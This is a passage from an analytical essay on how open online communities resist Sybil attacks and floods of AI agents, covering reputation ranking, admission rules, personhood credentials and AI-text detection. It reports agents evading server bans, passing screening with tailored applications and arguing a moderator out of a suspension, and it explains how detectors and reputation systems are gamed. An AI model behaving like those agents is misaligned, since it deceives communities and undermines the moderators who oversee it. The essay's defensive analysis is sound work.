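A network that cannot limit identities may still try to rank them. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric ranking method is Sybil-proof, apart from useless ones that give everybody the same score. A method is Sybil-proof if nobody can improve their standing by adding fake accounts. It is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links between accounts, so that renaming the accounts would change nothing. Prost's example of a symmetric method is a basic version of PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages.

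Suppose Ana is the most trusted member of a network. An attacker can build a copy of the entire network from fake accounts, with a fake link for every real one. The fake account in Ana's position then has the same pattern of links as Ana, so a symmetric method has to give it the same score.

Methods that rely on a majority have a related weakness. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service through which agents rate tools, websites and one another. In simulations, its scores for unreliable agents were on average within 0.017 of their true success rates. Malicious raters who gave every honest agent a zero did almost no damage while they were a clear minority. As they approached half of all raters, Cairn suddenly began to classify nearly all the honest agents as bad. If extra identities are free, one attacker can create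 enough raters to reach that share. Moltbook owners had 88 agents on average, and an owner with that many could have outvoted 87 people who had one each.

Cheng and Friedman also found Sybil-proof methods, which measure trust from a particular starting point. One common approach, maximum flow, treats trust like water flowing through pipes. If you trust Ana up to 10 units and she trusts Ben up to 5, at most 5 units can flow from you to Ben through her. An attacker can create links of any size among fake accounts, but your trust reaches those accounts only through links that real people have made to them, which researchers call attack edges. If there are three attack edges of one unit each, no fake account can get more than 3 units from you, however many fake accounts there are. The attacker's copy of Ana does not help, because your links lead to the real one.

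Tran, Min and colleagues (2009), in *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, used this idea to count votes and limited an attacker to about one bogus vote per attack edge. SybilGuard, an earlier system, decides which accounts to accept as separate people by tracing random routes through a social network. Routes from two honest members usually cross, while routes from a cluster of fakes can reach the honest members only across the few attack edges. Tran and colleagues estimated that SybilGuard's successor, SybilLimit, would accept 10 to 30 fakes per attack edge in a network of a million people.

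All of these systems assume that attack edges are scarce. *Distributed Computing Column 43*, which introduces an article by SybilGuard co-creator Haifeng Yu, gives the intuition that an attacker can easily create identities but will struggle to form links with honest users. Prost cites research in which attackers defeated such defences by targeting loosely connected members at the edge of the network.

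Agents may undermine the assumption more generally. Suppose an operator's agents send friendly, well-informed messages to 10,000 people, and 5% follow back. The operator then has 500 attack edges, enough for about 500 bogus votes under the voting system, or 5,000 to 15,000 accepted fakes at SybilLimit's rate. The 5% is invented, but the emails that reached Kgomo and Shevlin suggest that agents can write messages people take seriously. A network could demand stronger evidence of trust than a follow, such as a user's explicit promise that they know the other person. That would exclude more fakes but also more honest newcomers, because the network can't distinguish a newcomer whom nobody knows from a fake with no attack edges.

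Designers have therefore mostly tried to limit how much an attacker gains. In *MeritRank*, for example, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) call their system "Sybil tolerant" and conjecture that no decentralized reputation system can have every desirable property.

### Ratings based on what agents pay

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses payments to rate online services that agents buy from, because paying someone costs money while following an account is free. It draws on 66 million payments made over 157 days through x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services automatically. The payments totaled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. The researchers did the work at Circle, which issues the digital dollars that most of these buyers used.

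Suppose your agent pays a weather service, and another buyer pays both that service and a translation service your agent has never used. Anduin counts this as evidence in favour of the translation service, in proportion to the amounts involved. A fraudster who owns a fake translation service can create a thousand fake buyers to pay it and get the money straight back. But each fake buyer also has to pay the weather service, which keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues proved that the fake service's score cannot exceed what the fraudster has spent this way, however many fake buyers there are.

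They tested several rankings on 813 buyers who went on to pay an established provider for the first time. For each ranking, they measured how often it had put that provider first, and how much a fraudster would have to spend to place a fake provider first, or in the top ten, for all 813 buyers.

| What the ranking counts | Correct first choice | Cost of first place | Cost of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
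| All buyers of a service | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Money spent by buyers who share one of your providers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of buyers who share one of your providers | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Anduin's best method | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

Anduin predicted purchases about as well as the best simple method, and manipulating its ranking to put a fake service first cost 23 times as much. The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. Counting all buyers looks safer still only because a fake service would have to overtake the most popular one in the whole market.

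Whether that cost deters fraud depends on what first place is worth, as in the inequality above. First place costs about $10 per buyer, and a place in the top ten costs about $1.40. Capturing only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612, would cost $291. A fraudster who could divert even a small part of that buyer's spending would make a profit.

The real cost may also be lower. The calculation treats every payment to an honest provider as a loss, even when the fraudster needs the service anyway, such as a weather forecast. The proof also assumes that the fraudster does not own any service the buyer already uses, so it does not cover someone who runs an honest weather service for a year and then promotes a fake translation service.

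The test covered only 813 of the 136,646 buyers in the period, fewer than 1%, because few of the others paid anyone again in the following month. New buyers get no ratings from Anduin, and new services have none until someone with a shared provider tries them. Purchases are also an imperfect sign of quality, since they show where buyers went and not whether they were satisfied.

Ramji and colleagues also tried counting the different days on which a buyer had paid a service. This raised the share of correct first choices to 25.5%, but they left the measure out of the main cost comparison because they could not put a price on waiting. That price could be very low per account for an operator with thousands of accounts waiting in parallel.

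ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries on the Ethereum blockchain, lets agents register an identity and lets others rate them. Ramji and colleagues cite earlier research that counted fewer than 4,000 such ratings in total and put the cost of manipulating the median reputation score in active agent marketplaces at $0.0027. They also note that agents can review themselves through other identities. A blockchain can guarantee that nobody has altered a rating since it was posted, but this is little help if the reviewer and the agent under review have the same owner.

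Anduin's method would be hard to copy on social networks because likes, follows and replies are free, and charging for them would drive people away. Prost proposes combining several signals and ranking each account by its weakest one, so that an attacker has to fake all of them. In simulations of a scientific publishing network, attackers lowered their own rank if they used more than a small amount of manipulation, whether with fake identities, groups that praised one another or floods of generated papers. But honest accounts' ranks also reflected the quality of their work less accurately, and nobody has built the system yet.

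## Deciding who may join

None of these methods can rank a new account, so a community also needs a boundary rule, which sets who may take part and on what terms. A good rule is easy for an honest person to meet but hard for an operator to meet for a thousand agents, and it doesn't give too much power to whoever does the checking. Every rule now in use falls short on at least one of these counts, and few have been properly tested.

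### Written applications

Many Mastodon servers ask newcomers to write a sentence or two about why they want to join. In *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* (aphyr, 2025), the programmer Kyle Kingsbury reports that only a handful of spammers got past this step in almost six years on a server for about 600 queer leather enthusiasts.

Then a user called mrfr applied, with a few sentences about consent, power exchange and classic leather gear. Kingsbury thought the text sounded slightly like a language model's, but so did some applications from real people, and mrfr got an account. Within hours the account was advertising a market research report on graphene batteries. Accounts with the same name had applied to other servers, each time with an application that suited the server. The application to a server with seven users said that mrfr loved experimental art.

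An honest applicant spends a few minutes on the form and then waits for an answer, while someone running AI agents can have a language model write a thousand tailored applications for a few dollars. Most of the work falls on the moderators. If a server gets ten applications a day and a moderator spends three minutes on each, reviewing them takes half an hour. The rise of more than 1000% that Szell reported at datasci.social would bring that to more than 110 applications and more than five and a half hours of review a day.

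The moderator has more applications to read, and the results are also worse. Suppose ten of the 110 applicants are people, and the moderator wrongly rejects one person in ten and wrongly admits one agent in five. The server then gains nine people and 20 agents. A stricter moderator would admit fewer agents but turn away more people, and Kingsbury points out that each wrongful rejection "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community."

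The moderator of The Wandering Shop, Managing Barista and Janitor, credited its approval requirement with sparing the server September's flood of sign-ups. Approval can help even when a moderator can't recognise machine-written text, because accounts can't post while they wait in the queue. Another administrator, quoted by IFTAS, held back every sign-up with "bp" in the name and rejected dozens by hand before finding a way to block them automatically. The queue kept the spam off his server but took up his time.

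Part of The Wandering Shop's advantage may also come from other servers admitting people at once, since spammers in a hurry will go there first. If every server made newcomers wait, spammers would have more reason to write good applications, as mrfr's operator did. By summer 2026, fediversereport, a newsletter account covering decentralized networks, was describing bots overwhelming the application process across many servers, so one moderator's good month is weak evidence that approval will keep working.

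Some administrators are therefore using software for the first review of sign-ups. The server toot.wales has been testing an automated screening tool because even a relatively large team of moderators could not catch everything quickly, according to FediForum's *Stefan’s Awesome Admin Tool for automated spam account management and other stuff* (2026). *Fediponics* (Downes, 2026) describes a service that scores every sign-up and shares warnings between servers. Its makers had announced that anyone could inspect the scoring code, but when Downes looked, the public repository seemed to have gone. Such a service gets more information as more servers join, so it could gain the kind of power over admissions that large mail providers have over email delivery.

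Asking more demanding questions doesn't solve the problem either. Matias (2026) recalls that some Black online communities asked applicants for photographs of their skin, or for a separate application to join as an ally, and that reviewing these took a lot of time and energy. Kingsbury considered interviewing applicants, but had heard from colleagues about job candidates who faked interviews using language models and live video manipulation.

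### Fees and deposits

On 7 September 2026 Jaz-Michael King of toot.wales, who posts as jaz (2026), complained that an AI agent was "rules-lawyering" him. He had suspended its account, and the agent appealed by listing what the server's policy prohibited and arguing that it had done none of it. It also wrote to the help line. Kingsbury had predicted a year earlier that spambots would start contesting moderators' decisions by email.

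King's server then began charging agents $100 for an account and $10 for each email to its staff, and required them to name a human owner. On 16 September jaz published a message from an agent called Arkady, which had registered before reading the policy. Arkady wrote that it could not meet the terms and asked him to delete the account.

A $100 fee is far more than most such agents hold, and at least ten times a new iLands agent's starting balance. But an agent's balance is a poor guide to what its operator could afford. In a post shared by Smith (2026), iLands' founder wrote that the company was covering much of the cost, and that only 173 of its more than 27,000 agents had run out of money.

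The larger weakness is that nobody has to pay before registering. Arkady left because it read the policy and respected it. On the same day, stux (2026), who runs mstdn.social, copied the charges in euros because agents had been ignoring that server's ban. An agent that ignores a ban has no more reason to obey a price list, and the server can bill its operator only if it can find them.

A fee works better if the server collects it first. In a comment on Kingsbury's post, Tim Bray reports that the Canadian server CoSocial.ca charges every member $50 a year. He thinks no spammer's business could survive that fee, and that it is probably much higher than necessary. A thousand accounts would cost $50,000 a year. By the deterrence inequality, the fee is more than enough to deter spam that earns $2 a round, but a fraudster who expects $500 from each victim would still pay it. For honest people,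 $50 is a small expense in Toronto but can be weeks of income elsewhere. Card companies also learn who the members are and can refuse to serve a community they dislike.

Another commenter describes a forum with more than 100,000 members that refused sign-ups from free email addresses. Members needed an address from a university, an employer or a domain of their own, and spam accounts fell drastically. The rule worked like a fee, because a spammer had to buy a new domain whenever the forum blocked the last one. It would also shut out most of the people who now use Gmail.

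A refundable deposit is gentler on honest newcomers. Suppose a server takes $20 and keeps it if moderators ban the account. If they wrongly ban one honest newcomer in a hundred, honest newcomers lose 20 cents on average, although the one who is banned loses the full $20 and people without $20 to spare can't join. A spammer who loses nine accounts in ten pays an average of $18 per account. But agents that break no rule get everything back, so a deposit doesn't stop them from sending a flood of polite letters. It also gives moderators money for every ban, which is an incentive to ban unfairly.

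### Paying with computing time

A server could instead require computing work, which takes no bank account or name. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed this for email in 1992. In hashcash, the best-known version, the sender's computer runs the recipient's address, the time and a number through a formula that produces a seemingly random string. The computer keeps changing the number until the string begins with enough zeros. This takes many attempts, but the recipient can check the result by running the formula once.

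Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, asked how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that a spamming computer cost at most $1 a day to run and that its owner would want to make another dollar. Spammers had at times charged 0.1 cents per email, so they could earn that $2 by sending 2,000 a day. To hold a machine to 2,000, each puzzle must take

86,400 seconds ÷ 2,000 = 43.2 seconds.

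An ordinary computer sent about 60 personal emails a day, which would leave a 33-fold margin if everyone's machines solved puzzles at the same speed. Spammers would buy machines up to four times as fast, which cuts the margin to about eightfold.

The price of hardware hardly matters when spammers hijack other people's computers. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million hijacked machines and aimed to reduce spam to 1% of legitimate mail. To meet that target, each machine could send only 250 messages a day, so the puzzle for each message would have to take 346 seconds. An ordinary computer would then need nearly six hours a day to send its 60 emails, and many people send more. They checked their estimates against records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and concluded that puzzles this hard would stop too many legitimate senders. A later summary by two other researchers gives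 the share of legitimate senders stopped as 1% or 13%.

Liu and Camp (2006) offered an answer in *When Proof of Work Works*, which kept the original estimates but required more work from strangers than from senders with a good record. In their simulation, an email normally required 10 seconds of computation, but after a filter detected spam, each of the sender's next 14 emails required 350 seconds. Spammers averaged 349 seconds per email and legitimate senders 52. The average for legitimate senders is well above 10 because the filter wrongly flagged 1% of good mail, which kept them at the higher rate about an eighth of the time. The scheme amounts to Friedman and Resnick's dues, collected in computing time. Clayton (2018), in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, remarks that nobody ever implemented it, because it is less simple than sending a proof with the email.

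Agents make the original objection stronger, because their operators already rent computing power and may rent it in bulk. If a processor costs four cents an hour, solving a 346-second puzzle costs about 0.4 cents, and a thousand sign-ups cost about $4. An honest person with an old phone might need half an hour to solve the same puzzle.

Proof of work returned to the Web in 2025, when many open-source projects installed Anubis, a program that makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it shows a page. It is better suited to slowing crawlers than to limiting who joins a community, because a crawler that fetches millions of pages may have to solve a great many puzzles. By August, though, the code-hosting site Codeberg was reporting that some crawlers could now solve the puzzles. Joining a community happens only once per account, so a puzzle at sign-up barely slows an operator who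 wants a thousand accounts. Still, proof of work gives no one power over admissions, and a Nostr relay can require it without asking who anyone is.

### Invitations and vouching

Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, normally admits only people whom a member has invited, and it publishes the tree of who invited whom. An honest person who doesn't know a member has to persuade a stranger to invite her. Someone running AI agents has the same difficulty, but only with the first agent, which can then invite the others. If every member could invite two people a month, one agent could become 729 accounts after six months and more than 2,000 after seven.

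However, the tree makes such a crowd easy to remove, because every fake account is on the same branch. Moderators who find ten of them can trace them back to the member who let the first one in. They then have to decide what to do about that member and any honest people further along the branch.

If a mistaken invitation has no consequences for the inviter, members can hand invitations to anybody, or sell them. But members will stop inviting people they don't know well if a mistake means losing their own accounts. Suppose one stranger in fifty turns out to be a spammer and a member values her account at $500. Each stranger she invites costs her $10 on average, and she gains nothing by it. Suspending her right to invite for a few months is a more sensible penalty, since it limits the damage she can do and still leaves her a reason to take small risks.

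Some open-source projects turned to vouching in 2026 after AI-written contributions overwhelmed their maintainers. In February the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool he built for his terminal program, Ghostty. A project that uses it keeps a public list of people who may contribute. Newcomers introduce themselves, and a maintainer adds them to the list. Maintainers can also mark people who behave badly as denounced. Projects can read one another's lists, so someone trusted by one project does not have to start again at another.

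Sharing lists spreads mistakes along with trust. If ten projects import the same list, all ten will admit an agent that was carelessly vouched for and exclude a person who was unfairly denounced. A patient attacker can also earn trust by making real contributions. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, for more than two years. Other accounts, probably fakes, pressed the tired maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and hid a back door in the software, which an engineer discovered in March 2024. If the maintainer had vouched for Jia Tan before then, the vouch would have been sincere but mistaken.

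Invitations let existing members choose who joins, and members tend to know people like themselves. Kingsbury considered admitting only people who had met a moderator in person, but saw that this would exclude some of those who need the forum most, such as people who are closeted, isolated or living under a repressive government. A network can include an invitation-only server without harm, but it would no longer be open if every server worked that way.

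### Proving that someone is a person

A personhood credential would let a stranger join without knowing any member. In a 2024 paper, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues gave two requirements for it. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody should be able to link the holder's activity on different sites, even if the issuer and the sites compare records.

One way to do this starts with a secret number that a woman's phone generates and never reveals. The issuer checks that she is a real person who has not enrolled before, perhaps by examining her passport or scanning her eyes. Her phone then sends the issuer a scrambled version of the number that nobody can unscramble, and the issuer adds it to a public list.

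When she joins a forum, her phone combines the secret with the forum's name to produce a code. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof that the code comes from a secret whose scrambled version is on the list. The proof reveals nothing else, so the forum can verify that she is one of perhaps a million people, but not which one.

If she tries to open a second account on the same forum, or to return after a ban, her phone produces the same code and the forum can refuse her. On another forum the code is different, and nobody can match the two. Unlike Friedman and Resnick's sealed envelope, this method lets her join any number of communities without going back to the issuer.

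World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, is the largest deployment of this kind. It scans people's irises with a metal sphere called an Orb and had enrolled more than ten million people by 2025. Governments may soon be larger issuers, since European Union law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A state that knows who its residents are could issue a personhood credential through its wallet, though the wallet is not automatically one. Replies to fediversereport suggested public libraries as issuers, since they already check people in person and are accountable to their towns. Another reply noted the irony that people who had fought identity checks for age might soon campaign for checks that prove users are human.

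An honest person has to make one trip or have one scan, and worry about what happens to the data. An operator who wants a thousand accounts on one site needs a thousand people. That is a real obstacle, but the operator may be able to hire them. In 2023 there were reports of a black market in China for World identities from poorer countries, at about $30 each, or $30,000 for a thousand.

Idena, a blockchain network, shows how renting accounts can undermine a careful design. It made participants all over the world solve puzzles at the same moment so that nobody could take the test twice. Simultaneous testing was one of the conditions that Douceur thought unrealistic. Puja Ohlhaver, Mikhail Nikulin and Paula Berman found that organisers got round the test by paying real people to take it and then controlling their accounts, so each account had a separate person behind it who had no say in what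 it did.

A personhood credential also can't show who writes the posts, because its holder can connect an agent to her account and leave it running. The credential only limits her to one such account per site.

Issuers also can't or won't enrol some people, such as refugees without papers and people who refuse to have their eyes scanned. Regulators share some of these worries. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting scans in Spain in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it in 2025 to delete the data it had gathered in Kenya. An issuer that many sites trust can shut someone out of almost all of them by refusing her a credential, and a government could issue extra ones to its own propagandists. Having several issuers weakens that power, but a site that accepts five issuers may have to allow each person five accounts.

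### When verification is worth its cost

Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, offers a model of this trade-off. Under verified pseudonymity, someone checks privately that a member is a unique person, and the member then appears in public under a lasting pseudonym. Let *n* be the share of potential members who take part and *h* the share of contributions that are abusive. Taking part is worth

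*b* + *μn* − *λh*

to each member, where *b* is a baseline, *μ* measures how much people gain from company, and *λ* how much abuse spoils it. Newcomers also expect some benefit *R* from their future standing, and verification costs them *τ* in time and lost privacy. If people's other costs of joining are spread evenly between 0 and 1, participation settles at

*n* = (*b* + *R* − *τ* − *λh*) / (1 − *μ*).

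So, other things equal, verification attracts more people than it repels only if *λ* times the fall in abuse is greater than *τ*. With invented values of 0.5 for *λ* and 0.05 for *τ*, abuse has to fall by more than ten percentage points. If abuse doesn't fall and *μ* is 0.5, the community loses a tenth of its potential members, twice the loss from the burden alone, because some people leave when others do.

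In the model, verification reduces abuse by making a ban harder to escape. Makridis adds a record of good standing that members can't sell or transfer, so they have more to lose. He prefers this to requiring real names, and his main evidence comes from South Korea. In the late 2000s, the country made large websites check users against national registration numbers and keep the records for months. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2012. By then commenting had declined, with no convincing sign that malicious posts had fallen much.

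That is a good reason to avoid compulsory real-name checks, but it doesn't show that verified pseudonyms would do better. Makridis has no measurements of how his design performs, and the model assumes that each participant makes one contribution, whereas an owner of a thousand agents would make many. He deals with agents separately, by charging tokens for attention and making influence grow with the square root of what a member stakes. Under that rule, a member who stakes 100 units gets ten votes, but one who could split them across 100 identities would get 100. The square root therefore restrains rich members only if the number of identities each can hold is already limited.

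### Credentials for agents

Agents can carry their own credentials. Web Bot Auth, which an Internet Engineering Task Force working group is developing, lets a site check which domain's operator signed a web request, much as DKIM does for email. The signature covers the site's name and an expiry time, so nobody can reuse it on another site or after it expires. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025.

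Signing requires no work from people who browse by hand and almost none from operators, even those with a thousand agents. It lets a site admit a trusted operator's agents, slow them down or block them all at once. It also stops impostors from using a well-behaved bot's name, which was a problem with robots.txt. But the network companies that check signatures for millions of sites and keep lists of recognised agents may gain power, because a small operator they leave out could lose access to much of the Web.

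Signatures identify only the agents whose operators want them identified. An agent that doesn't sign looks like a person using a browser, and a site can't reject every unsigned visitor without blocking nearly all of its human visitors. Enforcing compulsory identification for agents would therefore require people to prove that they are people, which brings back the difficulties of personhood credentials.

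As with email, a signature also identifies only a domain, not a person who would answer for damage. Toot.wales went further and required a named human owner, much as Wikipedia's bot approval does. Arkady declined, perhaps because its operator did not want to be named or did not know that Arkady was registering anywhere. Whatever the reason, the requirement worked, because a server has good grounds to refuse an agent that nobody will answer for.

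### Humans only, or agents welcome if declared

Datasci.social has tried both approaches. Its *Clarifying the spam rule* (2025) allowed automated posts if the account had permission, carried Mastodon's label for automated accounts and posted no more than once a day. The moderators wanted such posts "used sparingly" so that they would not crowd out members' own. The flood of sign-ups and the new rule, "Only human users", came less than nine months later.

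Servers that admit only humans do so partly because members come to read what other people write. wptoots.social's *Account Types* bars even harmless bots that report on software projects, to keep the server's content "based around real words written by real people." The rule also reduces argument, since the agent that appealed to King could deny every activity on a list of prohibited ones but could hardly deny being an agent. Moderators need only ask what an account is, without judging whether its posts are any good.

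However, a ban most affects agents that admit what they are. Arkady would have obeyed it, unlike an agent posing as an illustrator. If admitting to being an agent always leads to a ban, operators who want their agents to stay will tell them to hide it. In *policy on bot accounts*, a discussion among members of an online community (Du Coeur and Ammar, 2025), Du Coeur argued that because bots are difficult to tell from people, it is wiser to act against manipulation or excessive posting whoever is responsible. Ammar agreed and suggested letting people declare an automated account when they sign up. Hachyderm's *Bot and Post Automation* goes further and requires every bot account to be verified with the server.

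A ban also needs a definition of "human". Most communities that want only human members presumably still want a spam filter, and Matias points out that automation spares moderators some of the strain of looking at disturbing material. A server that excluded every machine would put more of that strain on its volunteers.

The weakness of "welcome if declared" is that it doesn't limit how many agents join. One post a day is a modest limit for one agent, but a thousand declared agents could post a thousand times a day without breaking a rule. A server that welcomes agents therefore needs a cap on their total number, for example one for every fifty active members, as well as a limit on each. It should also count agents by operator, or the first company to apply could take every place.

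For a small community with a few volunteers, "humans only" is the better default, with exceptions for useful bots whose owners ask first. The rule is easy to state and doesn't commit anyone to supervising strangers' software. It would be a mistake for every server in a network to adopt it, though, because agents could then join only by hiding what they are. Larger servers with paid staff or good tools can more easily accept declared agents, and smaller servers can decide whether to receive those agents' posts.

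## Noticing violations

If a server bans agents or admits only declared ones, its moderators still have to notice when somebody ignores the rule. They may need to find out whether an account broke a norm, whether an agent was running the account, and who operates that agent. Tools that help with one of these tasks often don't help with the others.

### Which norms depend on spotting an agent

If an account posts insults or sends 500 replies in an hour, a moderator can act without knowing whether a person or a program is behind it. But to enforce Szell's rule at datasci.social, "Only human users", or a rule that agents must declare themselves, a moderator has to know whether an account is run by an agent. An agent can break either rule while being polite, accurate and helpful, so its conduct may never reveal that it is an agent. To enforce a cap on how many agents one company may run, a moderator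 also has to know who operates each agent.

Even when many accounts each post a reasonable amount but together cause a flood, moderators can usually respond to the pattern without proving that AI wrote the posts. This is a practical reason to follow Du Coeur's advice to act against excessive posting, whoever is responsible.

### How well people recognise AI

Most people barely do better than guessing when they try to tell AI text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged whether self-descriptions were written by a person or an AI, and were right 50 to 52% of the time. It also cites older research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. University lecturers who read excerpts in the style of German theses recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, according to the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?*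 (2026).

People who often write with chatbots are much better at recognizing AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), four people who did not write with language models caught 56.7% of AI-written articles and wrongly flagged 52.5% of human ones, while five people who often wrote with them caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. The sample is tiny, and a whole article offers many more clues than a two-sentence post, but a moderator who uses these tools daily probably does better than the averages.

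Conversation does not reliably reveal which participants are AI agents. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people chatted in groups that mixed humans with AI agents and then told them apart with 72% accuracy. But only half of the participants they judged to be human were human, and they mistook about a third of the humans for AI. These figures imply that about 28% of the participants they judged were human, so someone who called everybody an AI would also have scored 72%.

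Groups can pool clues to spot AI-generated content, at least in images and videos. Members of the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI discuss whether an image or video is real, and Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, checked 285 of their collective verdicts against answers supplied by the submitters. The forum was right 72% of the time. It wrongly called 55 of 166 real items AI and missed 24 of 119 AI items. The odds of a false alarm on a real item rose by about 16% a month as members grew more suspicious. Moderators who have just dealt with a flood of agents could easily grow more suspicious too, and mistake more people for agents.

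### How well software does it

Commercial detectors do much better on longer texts. In a test for *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on texts by recent AI models. But a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of human texts would still make no mistakes on 200 of them about one time in twenty. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on admissions essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. They very rarely labeled these essays "AI". GPTZero's false alarms became about ten times as common when the researchers also counted the label "mixed" and accepted less confident verdicts.

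Social media posts are shorter and more varied. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, built a detector for AI-generated posts by imitating what a malicious operator might do. They collected 73,521 messages by 6,326 Reddit and Telegram users. For each message, they gave a language model a profile of the user, and sometimes similar conversations the user had taken part in, and had it write a reply at the same point in the discussion. They then trained classifiers to tell the real messages from the imitations.

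The measure of success was the probability that the detector gives a random AI message a higher score than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new messages of the same kind, the best version scored 0.97. On posts from real Twitter bots that it had never encountered, no version scored above 0.72. But a moderator usually wants to judge an account, and one version reached about 0.97 on the same Twitter data when the scores of 20 posts per account were averaged.

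Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that these bots were easy to detect, because they predated today's models and other researchers had found them through posts that gave them away. Imitations by larger models were also harder to detect. The result still suggests that an agent that posts regularly leaves more evidence than one that has just signed up, so a server's moderators may learn more by watching new accounts for a few weeks than by studying their applications.

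Anyone can now try a version of this method on Bluesky. In October, Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe, 2026) released Botometer Blue, which gives an account a bot score based on its profile and a "slop score" based on its recent posts. OSoMe describes the scores as signals of automation, not a definitive classification.

A text detector also doesn't show whether a human runs an account. It may flag a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer, and it would have missed the 223 fake accounts that Post-X Society caught on its open server, because they published nothing. Rules that permit some AI help are especially hard to police, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes for peer review.

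Patterns of behaviour can fill some of these gaps. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends looking for accounts that become active at the same times, follow one another in unusually dense clusters, or repeat the same sequence of actions. It also warns that many published accuracy figures are too high because researchers compared bots with randomly chosen users. Telling a bot from a person who posts a lot is a harder and more realistic test.

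### Why so many suspects are human

Even a good detector can accuse a lot of people when agents are rare. Suppose 100 of a server's 1,000 accounts are agents, and a detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of humans. It flags 90 agents and 45 people, so a third of the accounts it flags are human. The result depends heavily on how common agents are among the accounts it checks:

| Agents per 1,000 accounts | Agents flagged | People flagged | Human share of those flagged |
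|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 900 | 810 | 5 | less than 1% |

The same software could be very useful for sorting applications during a surge in sign-ups but harmful if a moderator ran it on long-standing members.

Combining signals reduces the number of people wrongly flagged. If the server also had a test of behaviour with the same error rates, and the two tests made their mistakes independently, flagging only accounts that failed both would catch 81 agents and about two people. In practice the mistakes may overlap, because a volunteer who posts the same well-phrased welcome to every newcomer could fail both tests.

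False alarms also affect some people more than others. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites research finding that they are more common for non-native English speakers and scholars with distinctive styles. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that, in a sample of nearly 60,000 Reddit posts, an old detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of other posts. The gap is small and the detector is out of date, but a person whose style triggers a detector once is likely to trigger it again, and may do so on every server that uses it.

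Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their models to ban accounts automatically. A flag is a reasonable ground for a closer look or a polite question. Asking can work, as it did when TomWikiAssist admitted to a Wikipedia editor that it was an agent.

### Reports, labels and shared warnings

Open networks rely first on users to report violations. In its transparency report for 2025, Bluesky (2026) counted 9.97 million reports from 1.24 million people, about 3% of its users. Of these reports, 2.49 million were about spam and only about 63,000 were about bot accounts. The bot count is lower partly because Bluesky introduced more specific reporting options late in the year, but people probably also report mostly what an account did to them rather than whether it seems automated. Reports work least well against messages that seem fine individually, and agents can file false reports.

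Mastodon's voluntary label for automated accounts is a poor guide to how they behave. In March 2026, @proprietor@wandering.shop (2026) wrote that even the labelled agents they had seen, with one or two exceptions, behaved like spammers in some way, and urged people to report them. This is one user's impression, but it is consistent with the iLands emails, whose senders often disclosed what they were and were still a nuisance.

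Bluesky's AT Protocol lets independent services attach labels too. A labelling service publishes short tags about posts or accounts, such as "spam", and each user who subscribes to it can hide the tagged material, see a warning or ignore the tag. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* describes a tool for running such a service, in which a moderator opens a report and can close it without action, escalate it, add a label or order a takedown. *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation* explains that a post labelled "hide" stays visible to everyone who does not subscribe to the service that labelled it.

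This arrangement suits uncertain judgements about agents. Someone could run a service that labels probable agents, and a mistaken label would make a person less visible to the service's subscribers without closing her account. But most people keep the default settings, so the company behind the main app still has far more influence than an independent service. According to the programme for *Safety as Public Infrastructure?* (2026), a talk at the Berlin conference FediDay, critical moderation functions on the AT Protocol still depend on infrastructure that Bluesky runs.

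Investigators can also look for patterns across a whole network and warn everyone else. Post-X Society's *Like-legers op BlueSky* (2026) describes more than 100 accounts that had never posted but had given out thousands of likes to help players of the game Wolvesville earn a badge. The group could find them because Bluesky's data are open. It saw even more through its trap server, where new fake accounts rose from about seven a week in early September to 53 a week in November. Bluesky had already banned 167 of the 223 fake accounts. Post-X Society could see whom the accounts followed, including impostors of a Texas senator and a political commentator, but not whether those impostors had paid for the followers.

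### A propaganda network that kept growing

IFTAS has followed a much larger case since 15 September 2025. Its *Coordinated Pro-Russian Propaganda Network Targeting ActivityPub and ATProto Services* (2025) describes accounts, scattered across many Mastodon servers, that posed as news outlets such as the BBC and Euronews and linked to pro-Russian Telegram channels. A new account typically sat unused at first, sometimes for a week or more. It then followed a bridge, a service that copies Mastodon posts to Bluesky, and began posting, often in the main language of its server.

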